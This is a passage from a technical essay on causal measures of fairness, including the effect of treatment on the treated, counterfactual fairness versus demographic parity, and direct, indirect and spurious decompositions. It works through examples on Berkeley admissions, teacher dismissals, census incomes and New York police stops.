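where s is the applicant's sex and max_s means the larger of the figures for the two sexes. Each probability is a share of all applicants of that sex, not only of those who applied to department d. None of a million simulated datasets consistent with the Berkeley figures violated the condition. Passing the test does not prove fairness, however, and the paper concludes that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from the available data.

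No admission decisions could have failed this test. The left side cannot exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. The largest sum is 44%, for department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. Even if all six departments had accepted every man and rejected every woman, the figures would have passed. The test is therefore informative only where most applicants choose the same option.

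### Which answer is the right one

For women in the six departments, the ETT is about −14 points and the direct effect is about zero. The two quantities measure different things, so better data would not settle which one measures unfairness. That depends on whether it is unfair for sex to affect admission through the choice of department.

Bickel and his colleagues attributed the gap to biases in society that had steered women toward departments that were hard to get into, rather than to the committees. That judgement is reasonable if the question is how a committee treated the applications it received. But a university also decides how many places each department has and how welcome women are there. Someone who holds the university responsible for those decisions, or thinks it should make up for earlier pressure on women, has reason to count the effect through department choice. In *Fair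 Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) list the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination among the open questions about fair algorithms, most of which they consider matters for society rather than technical ones.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the difficulty. Their main definition of counterfactual fairness counts every effect of sex, including the effect through department, so the Berkeley decisions would fail it because of the raw gap. With Berkeley in mind, they give a second version in an appendix that ignores effects along paths someone has judged fair.

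If job type is a mediator in the example with 24 applicants, the rate the women would have had as men is the men's observed rate of 5/12, and the women's ETT is 0 instead of +1/12. The +1/12 is then the direct effect of sex on the women, with job type held fixed.

### When the third variable comes first

In an invented example from Makhlouf and colleagues, an automated system decides which teachers to dismiss at the end of the school year. The system is suspected of penalising teachers whose pupils were already weak when the year began, so the sensitive attribute is the initial level of the class, low or high. The school's location is a confounder because it influences both the attribute and the decision. Schools in high-income neighbourhoods have more high-level classes, and the system also takes location into account.

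The example consists of probabilities, with half of the teachers in each kind of neighborhood. For 1,000 teachers they work out as follows.

| Neighborhood | Initial level of class | Teachers | Dismissals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | low | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Low-income | high | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| High-income | low | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| High-income | high | 400 | 27 | 6.75% |

The system dismisses 29 of the 500 teachers with low-level classes and 29 of the 500 with high-level classes. Both rates are 5.8%, so the parity gap is zero. But in high-income neighborhoods, a teacher with a low-level class is almost four times as likely to be dismissed as a teacher with a high-level class.

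For the ETT of teachers with low-level classes, let a1 stand for a low-level class and a0 for a high-level one. Of these teachers, 80% work in low-income neighborhoods and 20% in high-income ones. With high-level classes in the same schools, their dismissal rate would have been

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6.75% = 2.95%.

The ETT is 5.8% − 2.95% = +2.85 percentage points. Dismissal is undesirable, so the positive sign means the low-level classes harmed these teachers. The classes account for about half of the group's 29 dismissals.

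For teachers with high-level classes, swap the labels. Only 20% of them work in low-income neighborhoods, and with low-level classes their rate would have been

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 25% = 20.2%.

Their ETT is 5.8% − 20.2% = −14.4 points. It is negative because having high-level classes protected them, so both figures show the same bias.

The second figure is five times as large because the two groups work in different places. In high-income neighborhoods, a low-level class raises the chance of dismissal by 18.25 points, and in low-income neighborhoods it lowers it by one point. Most teachers who actually have low-level classes work where such a class makes little difference:

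0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 18.25 = +2.85.

Most teachers with high-level classes work where a low-level class would have been disastrous:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−18.25) = −14.4.

The total effect does not show this difference. The dismissal rate would be 13% if every teacher had a low-level class and about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-level one. The difference of 8.6 points is midway between the 2.85 points of harm to one group and the 14.4 points of protection for the other. A union representing the teachers who were given low-level classes would want the 2.85-point figure, while a school board thinking of giving such classes to the other teachers would want the 14.4-point figure.

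The parity gap does not show the bias because two influences cancel out. Having low-level classes raises these teachers' dismissal rate by 2.85 points, but they mostly work in low-income neighborhoods, where the system dismisses few people. If they had high-level classes instead, their dismissal rate would be 2.85 points below that of the teachers who already have such classes.

Mistaking a confounder for a mediator, or the reverse, would therefore produce opposite errors in the two cases.

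| Group | Raw gap | Gap after adjusting for the third variable | Which one is the ETT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women at Berkeley, six departments | −14 points | about 0 | the raw gap, because sex influences department |
| Teachers with low-level classes | 0 | +2.85 points | the adjusted gap, because location influences class level |

An auditor who always adjusted would find no effect of sex at Berkeley, and one who never adjusted would find nothing wrong with the dismissal system. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the tables don't show the direction of causation, so the auditor has to use outside knowledge, here the order of events. A school has its location before anyone assigns its classes, while applicants choose a department long after their sex is determined.

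### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

If nothing causes the attribute and selection has not linked it to anything else, demographic parity and an ETT of zero are the same requirement. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, make a similar claim about counterfactual fairness, a stricter criterion. If they were right, an employer could satisfy counterfactual fairness by equalising acceptance rates, without the elaborate causal models that researchers build for that purpose.

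The first half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair system has an ETT of zero, and their assumption that people's hidden background factors are independent of the protected attribute rules out a spurious gap.

In the second half, they start from any system that satisfies demographic parity and build a causal model around it. They declare the system's output to be the hidden background factor and define a new system that returns that factor. The output has the same distribution in every group, so the supposed factor is independent of the attribute. The new system does not use the attribute, so changing the attribute cannot change its decision. It is therefore counterfactually fair under this model, although its decisions are identical to the old system's.

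Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data and two other datasets. Two simple procedures for equalising the groups' scores were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods based on counterfactual fairness. One of these procedures shifts and rescales each group's scores so that all groups have the same mean and spread.

Silva (2024), a co-author of Kusner's on the original definition, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only in the special case where the attribute has no causes and the system uses only background factors independent of it. Otherwise a counterfactually fair system can produce a parity gap, as the lottery over job types did in the hiring example. Kusner and colleagues had stated conditions under which parity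 follows in a supplement to their paper.

The disagreement is mainly over the second half. Silva's counterexample is a system that compares each person's test score with the mean and spread of their own group, much as the rescaling procedure does. Suppose it accepts everyone whose score is at least half a standard deviation above their group's mean. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, it accepts about 31% of each, so it satisfies demographic parity.

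The system accepts a woman who scored one standard deviation above the women's mean. Whether it would have accepted her as a man depends on how closely people's scores as women correlate with their scores as men. If the correlation is perfect, she would have scored one standard deviation above the men's mean, and the decision would be the same. If it is 0.5, her expected score as a man is half a standard deviation above the men's mean, and her chance of acceptance falls to 50%. The system is then not counterfactually fair. Nobody can estimate the correlation, because no one takes the test both as a woman and as a man. Silva points out that even an experiment would not reveal it.

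An analyst can rule out the correlation by assuming, for instance, that being male adds the same number of points to everyone's score. Silva shows that in this model, a linear score that satisfies demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. But parity implies counterfactual fairness here only because of the causal assumption.

Rosenblatt and Witter cite an earlier proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and reply that in their setting they can choose the model. Silva objects that the hidden factor in their model is a mathematical device with no causal meaning, so it cannot show what would have happened to anyone. This seems right as a reading of the definition of counterfactual fairness, which concerns the same individuals in a different world. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning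 that a company allowed to choose its own causal model can certify any system that satisfies demographic parity as counterfactually fair.

The ETT avoids the problem of the unknown correlation. In the test-score example, as long as nothing causes sex and selection plays no part, women would have been accepted at the men's rate of 31% had they been men. The correlation affects which women would have been accepted, but not how many. In this setting, Rosenblatt and Witter's title would therefore be accurate if it referred to the ETT criterion. In the teacher example, where the attribute has a cause, the title would be false even with that change, because the dismissal system satisfies demographic parity but has ETTs of +2.85 and −14.4 points.

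The stronger claim has persisted since Silva's reply. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the two theorems as showing that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, and gives this as one of its reasons for rejecting the criterion.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a more limited equivalence. Its model assumes that a variable V captures everything about a person that carries over to the counterfactual world. An analyst can calculate V from the person's characteristics and sensitive attribute. The rest is noise, such as a distracting neighbor who affects a pupil's homework, and the model redraws it when the attribute changes. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V.

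Redrawing the noise assumes a value for the correlation that Silva says no one can observe. If that assumption holds, a system that meets this condition also has an ETT of zero. Women and men with the same V are accepted at the same rate, so averaging the men's rates over the women's values of V gives the women's own rate. A system with an ETT of zero can still accept women and men at different overall rates if V is distributed differently in the two groups.

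## A hiring model in which both sexes lose

The biased dismissal system harmed teachers with low-level classes and protected the others, but some biases benefit no group. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented startup whose hiring disadvantages women and men equally, although the parity gap and the total effect are both zero.

Each applicant to the company has a hidden background factor U, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher U is, the more likely the applicant is to be a woman, and the more likely to be young. Three in ten applicants have a PhD, whatever their age or sex. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, Z be 1 for younger and 0 for older applicants, and W be 1 for those with a PhD. (The paper codes sex and age the other way round, which leaves the equations unchanged.) The model is

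U ~ N(0, 1)

A ~ Bernoulli(s(U)) and Z ~ Bernoulli(s(U)), where s(U) = e^U / (1 + e^U)

W ~ Bernoulli(0.3)

Y ~ Bernoulli((A + Z − 2AZ)/5 + W/6).

"Bernoulli(p)" means the variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expression A + Z − 2AZ equals 1 for older women and younger men, and 0 for younger women and older men. The company therefore gives older women and younger men an extra 20 percentage points. A PhD adds 16.7 points for anyone who has one. Since 30% of each group has a PhD, this raises every group's average by 5 points.

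Half of the applicants are women and half are young, but the hidden factor links the two, so more than half of the women are young. The probability that an applicant is a young woman is the average of s(U)² over the bell curve, which is 0.293. Dividing by the probability that an applicant is a woman, 0.5, shows that 58.7% of the women are young. By symmetry, 58.7% of the men are older.

| Applicants | Share of their own sex | Chance of being hired | Chance if they were the other sex |
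|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 58.7% | 5% | 25% |
| Older women | 41.3% | 25% | 5% |
| Younger men | 41.3% | 25% | 5% |
| Older men | 58.7% | 5% | 25% |

The company hires 0.587 × 5% + 0.413 × 25% = 13.3% of the women and the same percentage of the men, so the parity gap is zero. If all the applicants were women, half would be young and the company would hire 15%. If they were all men, it would also hire 15%, so the total effect is zero too.

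For the ETT, keep the women's ages and PhDs and change only their sex. As men, 0.587 × 25% + 0.413 × 5% = 16.7% of them would get jobs. Before rounding, the ETT is

13.26% − 16.74% = −3.47 percentage points.

The men's ETT is also −3.47 points, because 16.74% of them would be hired if they were women. The paper gives the women's figure as 0.036, calculated as the counterfactual rate minus the observed rate, but the equations give 0.0347. The February 2023 revision of *Causal Fairness Analysis* repeats the 0.036.

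Both sexes can lose because the number of jobs is not fixed. If every applicant changed sex and kept the same age, the company would hire 16.7% of them instead of 13.3%. If the number of jobs were fixed, the change could not help both groups.

### Effects that cancel between people

Being a woman rather than a man lowers a young applicant's chances by 20 points and raises an older applicant's by 20. The total effect gives the two age bands equal weight, because half of all applicants are young:

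0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0.

The women's ETT uses the women's own ages:

0.587 × (−20) + 0.413 × 20 = −3.47.

Female applicants are more likely than male applicants to be young, and the company penalises young women, so being a woman hurts the female applicants by 3.47 points on average. Most of the men are older, so being a woman would help them by 3.47 points on average. The total effect is the average of −3.47 and +3.47, which is zero.

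The ETT is therefore nonzero only because sex and age are associated. If they were independent, both sexes would have an ETT of zero, even though the company would still penalise young women and older men by 20 points. Even with the association, the ETT of −3.47 points is far smaller than the 20-point penalty a young woman faces. An auditor who has the applicants' ages can find this penalty by comparing women and men within each age band.

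Plečko and Bareinboim use the example to introduce a notion of power. They first call a measure admissible for a kind of discrimination if it is zero whenever that kind is absent. A nonzero value then proves that the discrimination exists, provided the causal assumptions hold. Of two admissible measures μ1 and μ2, the second is more powerful if, for every model M under consideration,

μ2(M) = 0 implies μ1(M) = 0.

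The more powerful measure detects every case the other detects, and possibly more. Power in this sense differs from statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect an effect in a sample of a given size. The total effect in the startup is exactly zero, so collecting more applications would not help.

Effects within groups are more powerful than the total effect in this sense, but only if the auditor checks both groups. The total effect is a weighted average of the effects of sex on the women and on the men, so it must be zero if the ETT is zero for both groups. An ETT of zero for the women does not imply that the ETT for the men is also zero.

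The effect in a subgroup chosen by the defendant can also be less informative than the average over everyone. In a second version of the startup, the chance of being hired rises with education, and men with less than 20 years of education get an extra 10 points. Because of this bonus, women's chances are about 9 points lower on average. The company replies in court that it is mostly concerned with highly educated applicants, and the effect is zero for those with more than 20 years of education. But the great majority of women have less education than that, and they still face a 10-point penalty.

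### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

In the startup's first model, sex does not influence who has a PhD, so the whole ETT is a direct effect. In general, sex may also affect the decision indirectly, through qualifications or other mediators. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, showed how to separate the direct and indirect effects within a group.

The method needs one more counterfactual. Let W stand for a woman's actual mediators, and let Y_a0,W be the decision she would receive if the employer treated her as a man while those mediators stayed as they are. The women in Pearl's version of Berkeley, who keep their choice of department but write "man" on the form, are an example. Subtracting and adding this rate gives

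ETT = [P(Y=1 | a1) − P(Y_a0,W=1 | a1)] + [P(Y_a0,W=1 | a1) − P(Y_a0=1 | a1)].

The first bracket is the direct effect, which compares how the employer treats these women with how it would treat men with the same mediators. The second is the indirect effect, which compares the women's actual mediators with those they would have had as men, when the employer treats them as men in both cases. Zhang and Bareinboim use the opposite sign for the ETT and write it as the direct effect of changing the attribute minus the indirect effect of changing it back. With the sign convention used here, the ETT is the sum of the two effects.

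Adding the spurious gap from the hiring table gives their full decomposition of the parity gap:

parity gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious gap.

If the recorded confounders z account for every common cause of sex and the decision, and no hidden factor influences both the mediators w and any of the other variables, each part has a formula in observable quantities:

- Direct effect = Σ [P(Y=1 | a1, w, z) − P(Y=1 | a0, w, z)] · P(w | a1, z) · P(z | a1)
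- Indirect effect = Σ P(Y=1 | a0, w, z) · [P(w | a1, z) − P(w | a0, z)] · P(z | a1)
- Spurious gap = Σ P(Y=1 | a0, w, z) · P(w | a0, z) · [P(z | a1) − P(z | a0)]

Each sum runs over all values of w and z. In each formula, the square bracket contains the only thing that differs: how the employer treats people, what mediators they have, or what confounders they have.

Zhang and Bareinboim split the 35.2-point parity gap of an invented decision rule into a direct effect of 7.5 points, an indirect effect of 4.6 and a spurious gap of 23.1. (One equation in the paper swaps the indirect and spurious figures, but its results for different policies confirm the order given here.) Removing the direct effect would leave a gap of 27.7 points, while removing the spurious part would leave 12.1. An employer would therefore shrink the gap only a little by treating equally qualified people alike.

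*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) applied the decomposition to 466,566 home loan records from Washington State in 2016. Lenders accepted Asian applicants almost as often as others, with a parity gap of −0.5 points. The estimated direct effect was −3.0 points, partly offset by an indirect effect of +0.9 and a spurious gap of +1.7. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The implied ETT for Asian applicants is about −2.1 points.

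These estimates depend heavily on which variables the analysis included and how it classified them. The only mediators were income and loan amount, so any difference in credit history between Asian and other applicants, for example, could appear as a direct effect of race. Kohankhaki and colleagues also treated loan type as a confounder, although loan type would be a mediator if race influences which loans people apply for.

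### Effects that cancel between paths

The ETT adds the direct and indirect effects together, so they can also cancel. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs. Sex affects education, so 150 of the women have degrees, compared with 100 of the men. Nothing causes the applicants' sex, and selection plays no part. The employer hires 60% of the men with degrees and 20% of the men without. For women, both rates are 10 percentage points lower, at 50% and 10%.

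| The 200 women | Number hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 75 + 5 = 80 | 40% |
| Treated as men, with their actual degrees | 90 + 10 = 100 | 50% |
| As men, with the degrees they would then have had | 60 + 20 = 80 | 40% |

The direct effect is 40% − 50% = −10 points and the indirect effect is 50% − 40% = +10 points. The ETT, the parity gap and the total effect are all zero, although the employer penalises every woman for her sex. Recording more applicants would not change this result.

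Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case. The ETT of the group under study was less than one point, but it consisted of a direct effect of about +81 points and an indirect effect of about −80.

Looking at smaller groups exposed the bias in the startup because the positive and negative effects fell on different people. It may not help when they fall on the same person. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with the startup's salaries. Let M be 1 for men and 0 for women. Performance W and salary Y follow the equations

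W = −M + U_W

Y = M + W + U_Y,

where U_W and U_Y are background factors unrelated to sex. Women perform one unit better than they would have as men, and the executive who sets the salaries, through an unconscious bias, pays men one unit more than women who perform equally well. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = M − M + U_W + U_Y = U_W + U_Y.

Sex cancels out of the salary formula, so every employee earns exactly what he or she would have earned as the other sex. The salaries therefore satisfy both counterfactual fairness and the ETT criterion. Yet a woman earns one unit less than a man who does the job equally well. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that a total effect of zero, even for every individual, does not rule out direct discrimination. They also warn that training a system to make the total effect zero may have harmful side effects, since the system can do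 so by introducing a direct penalty that offsets an indirect advantage.

### When the total is the right target

Silva defends counterfactual fairness with two objections to the salary example. One is that the criterion was meant for building new predictions, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim use it to judge existing salaries. This is a fair point about its original purpose, but it does not defend auditors' use of the ETT to judge existing decisions.

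Silva's second and more important objection is that nobody has to use the total effect. An analyst who considers performance a fair basis for pay can use the version of counterfactual fairness that ignores fair paths, which the biased salaries would fail. Choosing the total effect means deciding that the influence of sex on performance should not affect pay either. People should then be paid according to U_W, the part of performance that sex does not affect. Since U_W = W + M, this adds one unit to the men's measured performance, which is how the executive sets salaries, apart from the random term U_Y. Silva writes that if the result seems wrong, "we have nobody to blame but ourselves", because we chose to discard the information about sex that performance contains.

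So the extra unit for men is discrimination if the women's better performance deserves reward, and a correction if that performance is an unfair advantage. We can't tell which from the equations, just as we couldn't tell from the Berkeley records whether the effect through department choice was fair.

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) do not accept a zero total as enough, even when every path is unfair. Their criterion, causal statistical parity, requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects each to be zero, except along paths that an employer can justify as a business necessity. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same definition.

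This stricter rule would detect the penalty in the degree example, but it can be restrictive. If a salary formula adds a multiple of M to a multiple of W, it must ignore sex to have no direct effect and ignore performance to have no indirect effect. The employer would then have to pay everyone the same, apart from random differences. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that the requirement can be strong in practice and allow it to cover only some of the paths.

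The case for the total effect is also weaker for a group than for an individual. In the salary example, the extra unit goes to the same man whose sex lowered his performance, so the correction is exact. In the degree example, suppose every woman without a degree would also have lacked one as a man.

| Women | Number | Chance of being hired | Chance as men | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
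| Would have a degree as either sex | 100 | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| Have a degree only because they are women | 50 | 50% | 20% | +30 |
| Would have no degree as either sex | 50 | 10% | 20% | −10 |

The differences average zero because 150 women lose 10 points each and 50 gain 30 each. But the employer's penalty offsets an educational advantage that most of these women never had. So even someone who considers every effect of sex unfair has reason to object to this system, although its ETT is zero.

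## Income in census data and arrests in New York

Khademi and colleagues estimated the ETT, which they call FACT, from two public datasets. They had to estimate it because the equations behind real records are unknown, whereas the ETT of an invented company can be calculated exactly from its known equations. The datasets are Adult, which contains census records of Americans' incomes, and the New York police department's record of the people its officers stopped in 2014.

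### Matching each woman with a similar man

Khademi and colleagues match each woman with the most similar man, whose income stands in for what she would have earned as a man. If m(i) is the man matched to woman i, and there are n women, the simplest estimate of the ETT is the average difference within the pairs:

(1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − Y_m(i)).

If the members of every pair have exactly the same characteristics, this gives the same answer on average as the adjustment formula from the age example.

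Exact matches are rare in detailed records. After Khademi and colleagues removed incomplete entries from the Adult dataset, it contained 46,033 people and 45 features besides sex, and exact matching found no pairs.

The usual solution is to match on the propensity score, which here is the probability that a person with recorded characteristics x is a woman:

e(x) = P(A=a1 | x).

Someone in an occupation where most workers are women tends to have a high score. Two people with the same score may differ in age and occupation, but among all people with a given score, the women and the men have the same mix of recorded characteristics. Matching on the score can therefore make the two groups comparable on all 45 features, provided the scores are accurate.

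Khademi and colleagues estimated the scores by logistic regression and used them in four ways. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each woman with the man whose score is closest to hers. A second version adds a caliper, which rules out any man whose score is more than a quarter of a standard deviation from hers. Mahalanobis matching pairs her with the man within the caliper who is most similar to her in the characteristics themselves. Full matching sorts everyone into sets that contain at least one woman and one man, and weights the men so that they represent the women in their set. The same man can be matched to several women, so nearest-neighbor matching used 4,922 men for 13,330 women.

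A researcher needs to check that the matched groups are alike before comparing their incomes. In the Adult data, the average scores of women and men were 3.35 standard deviations apart before matching. Nearest-neighbor and full matching reduced the difference to 0.0009, and the two caliper methods reduced it to 0.07 and 0.06. Equal average scores do not guarantee that the groups have similar ages or hours of work, so Khademi and colleagues also plotted the distribution of each feature, though the plots they published cover three features of an artificial dataset.

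The initial difference of 3.35 standard deviations means that few women had scores like those of most men. Khademi and colleagues discarded people whose scores had no counterpart in the other group, and full matching used 28,650 of the 46,033 people. One column in the public Adult file records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which nearly determines the person's sex. If that column was among the 45 features, it could explain why so many people had no counterpart. If any women were discarded, the estimate is an ETT only for women who resemble some of the men.

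The last step is a regression on the matched and weighted records:

log odds of Y=1 = δ + γA + θ·X,

where A is 1 for women, X stands for the other features, and γ is the estimate of FACT. The regression corrects for differences that remain after matching. The estimate is "doubly robust", which means that in large samples it is right if either the matching or the regression equation is right. Both still depend on the assumption that no hidden confounder exists.

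Khademi and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 artificial records in which the protected attribute had no effect. It correctly gave four estimates close to zero, around 10⁻¹⁷, which is the size of a computer's rounding errors, although two of them were statistically significant. The test was easy because the outcome was an exact weighted sum of five recorded features, so a regression on those features would have fitted it perfectly without any matching.

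### Women's odds of earning more than $50,000

The outcome in the Adult data is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To estimate FACE, the whole-population measure, Khademi and colleagues weighted people instead of matching them. Each person's weight is their sex's overall share of the data divided by the probability of their sex given their characteristics. A man with characteristics typical of women counts for more than one person, and the weighted groups of women and men each resemble the whole population. A regression of the same form then gives the FACE coefficient.

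In the table, the odds ratio is the women's odds of earning over $50,000 divided by the men's. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Method | Women matched | Men matched | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population (FACE) | – | – | −1.069 | 0.361 | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| FACT, nearest neighbor | 13,330 | 4,922 | −0.637 | 0.128 | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
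| FACT, caliper | 13,301 | 5,258 | −0.650 | 0.113 | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| FACT, Mahalanobis | 13,301 | 5,838 | −0.586 | 0.131 | 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| FACT, full matching | 13,330 | 15,320 | −0.573 | 0.115 | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.71 |

All five estimates show women doing worse than similar men, and none is likely to be due to chance. It is less clear that FACE and FACT differ. An odds ratio of 0.34 is much lower than 0.56, but the FACE interval is wide and contains all four FACT estimates.

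The regression has a single coefficient for sex, so it assumes that being a woman multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If that is true, the FACE and FACT coefficients estimate the same number and differ only by chance. Otherwise, each is a different weighted average of unequal effects, and neither has a simple meaning.

The ETT is also defined as a difference in rates, which an odds ratio alone does not determine. With an odds ratio of 0.56, if 10% of the women would have earned over $50,000 as men, about 6% do as women, a loss of 4 percentage points. The loss is 14 points if 50% would have earned that much as men.

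Odds ratios also do not average the way rates do. Suppose half of the women would have had an 80% chance as men, the other half would have had a 10% chance, and being a woman multiplies each woman's odds by 0.56. Their chances as women are then 69% and 6%, so the rate for the whole group is 37.5% instead of 45%. The ETT is −7.5 points, and the group's odds ratio is 0.73 even though each woman's is 0.56. A researcher could get the ETT from the regression by predicting each woman's chance as a man and subtracting the average from the women's actual rate. Khademi and colleagues report only coefficients and odds ratios.

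FACE and FACT are defined for decision functions, such as classifiers, but the outcomes here are recorded incomes, which no single employer or computer program decided. The results therefore describe pay in the American labor market. A classifier trained on the same records could have a larger or smaller ETT. Part of that ETT would be easier to measure, because an auditor could change the sex in each woman's record and run the classifier again. The auditor would then only have to estimate how the rest of her record would have differed if she had been a man.

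### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists were comparing women's pay with that of similar men long before researchers in machine learning took up the question. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method that splits the difference between two groups' average wages into an explained and an unexplained part. It starts with a separate wage equation for each sex. Let X̄1 and X̄0 be the average characteristics of women and men, such as years of experience. If each equation is a straight line, the average wages are

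Ȳ1 = α1 + β1·X̄1 for women and Ȳ0 = α0 + β0·X̄0 for men.

Subtracting and adding α0 + β0·X̄1, the average wage women would receive under the men's equation, gives

Ȳ1 − Ȳ0 = [Ȳ1 − (α0 + β0·X̄1)] + β0·(X̄1 − X̄0).

The term in square brackets is the unexplained part. The other term, the explained part, is the difference in characteristics valued at the men's rates of pay.

Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $1 for each year of experience, and women earn $9 plus $0.80 for each year. The women average 10 years of experience and the men 15, so the women earn $17 an hour on average and the men $25. Under the men's equation, the women would earn $20. The unexplained part of the wage gap is 17 − 20 = −$3, and the explained part is 20 − 25 = −$5.

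The unexplained part equals the ETT for women if the men's equation is correct for the range of experience that women have, there is no hidden confounder, and sex does not influence the characteristics. The $20 is then the average wage the women would earn if they were men, and the explained part is the spurious gap. If sex does influence experience, the unexplained part is only the direct effect, and the part economists call explained includes the indirect effect.

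The choice of equation matters for the same reason as in the hiring example with 24 applicants. Under the women's equation, the men would earn 9 + 0.8 × 15 = $21 instead of $25. The effect of being a woman would therefore be −$4 for the men, compared with −$3 for the women.

Matching uses individual men instead of the men's wage equation, so it works even if pay does not rise in a straight line with experience. The regression that Khademi and colleagues run after matching is more restrictive than the Oaxaca–Blinder equations in one respect, because it gives women and men the same return on each characteristic.

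### Matching on occupation and marital status

The features in the Adult data include occupation, marital status and weekly hours of work, all of which a person's sex may influence. Matching a woman with a man in the same occupation removes any effect that sex had on her pay through her choice of occupation or an employer's refusal to hire her for a better job. Khademi and colleagues concede in a footnote that their estimates probably represent direct effects, and that adjustment may be unnecessary for sex and race because the other recorded variables are unlikely to cause them.

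If nothing causes sex and there is no selection bias, the ETT equals the raw gap, as at Berkeley, and no matching is needed. The odds ratio of 0.56 compares women's pay only with that of men who have similar jobs, hours and family circumstances. If being a woman also lowers pay by leading to work in lower-paid occupations, this comparison understates how negative the full ETT is.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, criticise Khademi and colleagues for not separating characteristics that precede the treatment from those that follow it. They propose treating the attribute as something a particular decision-maker perceives at a particular time. If a recruiter learns an applicant's sex at an interview, the applicant's education is already fixed, so the researcher can match on it. The interview score comes afterwards, and if a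 biased interviewer lowered it, matching women and men on it would hide the bias.

This works well for a single employer's decision, although it leaves out any earlier discrimination. It is harder to apply to census incomes, because someone's occupation comes before this year's pay rise but after the decision to hire them, and the Adult data do not record which employer perceived what, or when.

### Arrests of the men police stopped

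For the New York data, Khademi and colleagues started with 45,787 stops from 2014. They kept only the complete records of men whom the police had classified as "Black-Hispanic" or white, which left 7,593 records with 73 features besides race. The outcome is whether the stop led to an arrest. An arrest is undesirable, so an odds ratio above 1 means the Black-Hispanic men did worse.

| Method | Black-Hispanic men matched | White men matched | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
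|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population (FACE) | – | – | 0.273 | 0.126 | 0.030 | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.68 |
| FACT, nearest neighbor | 2,605 | 1,305 | 0.049 | 0.186 | 0.788 | 1.05 | 0.73 to 1.51 |
| FACT, caliper | 2,605 | 1,414 | 0.246 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 1.28 | 0.93 to 1.75 |
| FACT, Mahalanobis | 2,605 | 1,264 | 0.324 | 0.183 | 0.078 | 1.38 | 0.97 to 1.98 |
| FACT, full matching | 2,605 | 4,958 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.364 | 1.17 | 0.84 to 1.63 |

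White men outnumber "Black-Hispanic" men by almost two to one. This is surprising because *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) reports that the vast majority of people in the stop records for 2003 to 2013 were not white. "Black-Hispanic" is therefore probably the police category for people who are both Black and Hispanic. If so, the analysis leaves out most of the Black men and most of the Hispanic men the police stopped.

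The FACE estimate is statistically significant, but none of the FACT estimates are. Khademi and colleagues conclude that FACT provides no evidence of racial bias in arrests, while FACE and an earlier counterfactual fairness analysis by Kusner and colleagues do. They suggest that the results differ because fairness on average does not imply fairness to individuals, and because FACE and FACT average over different people.

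Both points are correct in theory, but the estimates don't differ enough to need explaining. The FACE estimate lies inside all four FACT intervals. The Mahalanobis estimate is larger than the FACE estimate and fails to reach significance only because its standard error is also larger. The FACE and full-matching coefficients differ by 0.118, less than either standard error.

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the arrests were fair. All four FACT estimates are above 1. The full-matching interval is consistent with equal treatment, but also with odds of arrest 63% higher for Black-Hispanic men than for similar white men. Supporting a claim of fairness would require an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

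### People the police did not stop

A more basic problem is that the police records contain only people whom officers stopped, and race may affect whom officers stop. Knox and colleagues argue that the stopped white and minority civilians are therefore not comparable, even if race is effectively random among all the people officers see.

The unit of analysis is the encounter, in which an officer sees a civilian. The counterfactual replaces the civilian with someone of another race and keeps the place, time and conduct the same. In some encounters, such as an assault in progress, an officer would stop anyone. In others, such as jaywalking, the officer might stop only a minority civilian. The records then contain serious cases for civilians of all races, but minor cases only for minority civilians.

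Suppose officers see 1,000 minority men and 1,000 white men, whose conduct is the same.

| Conduct | Minority men seen | Stopped | Arrested | White men seen | Stopped | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Minor | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

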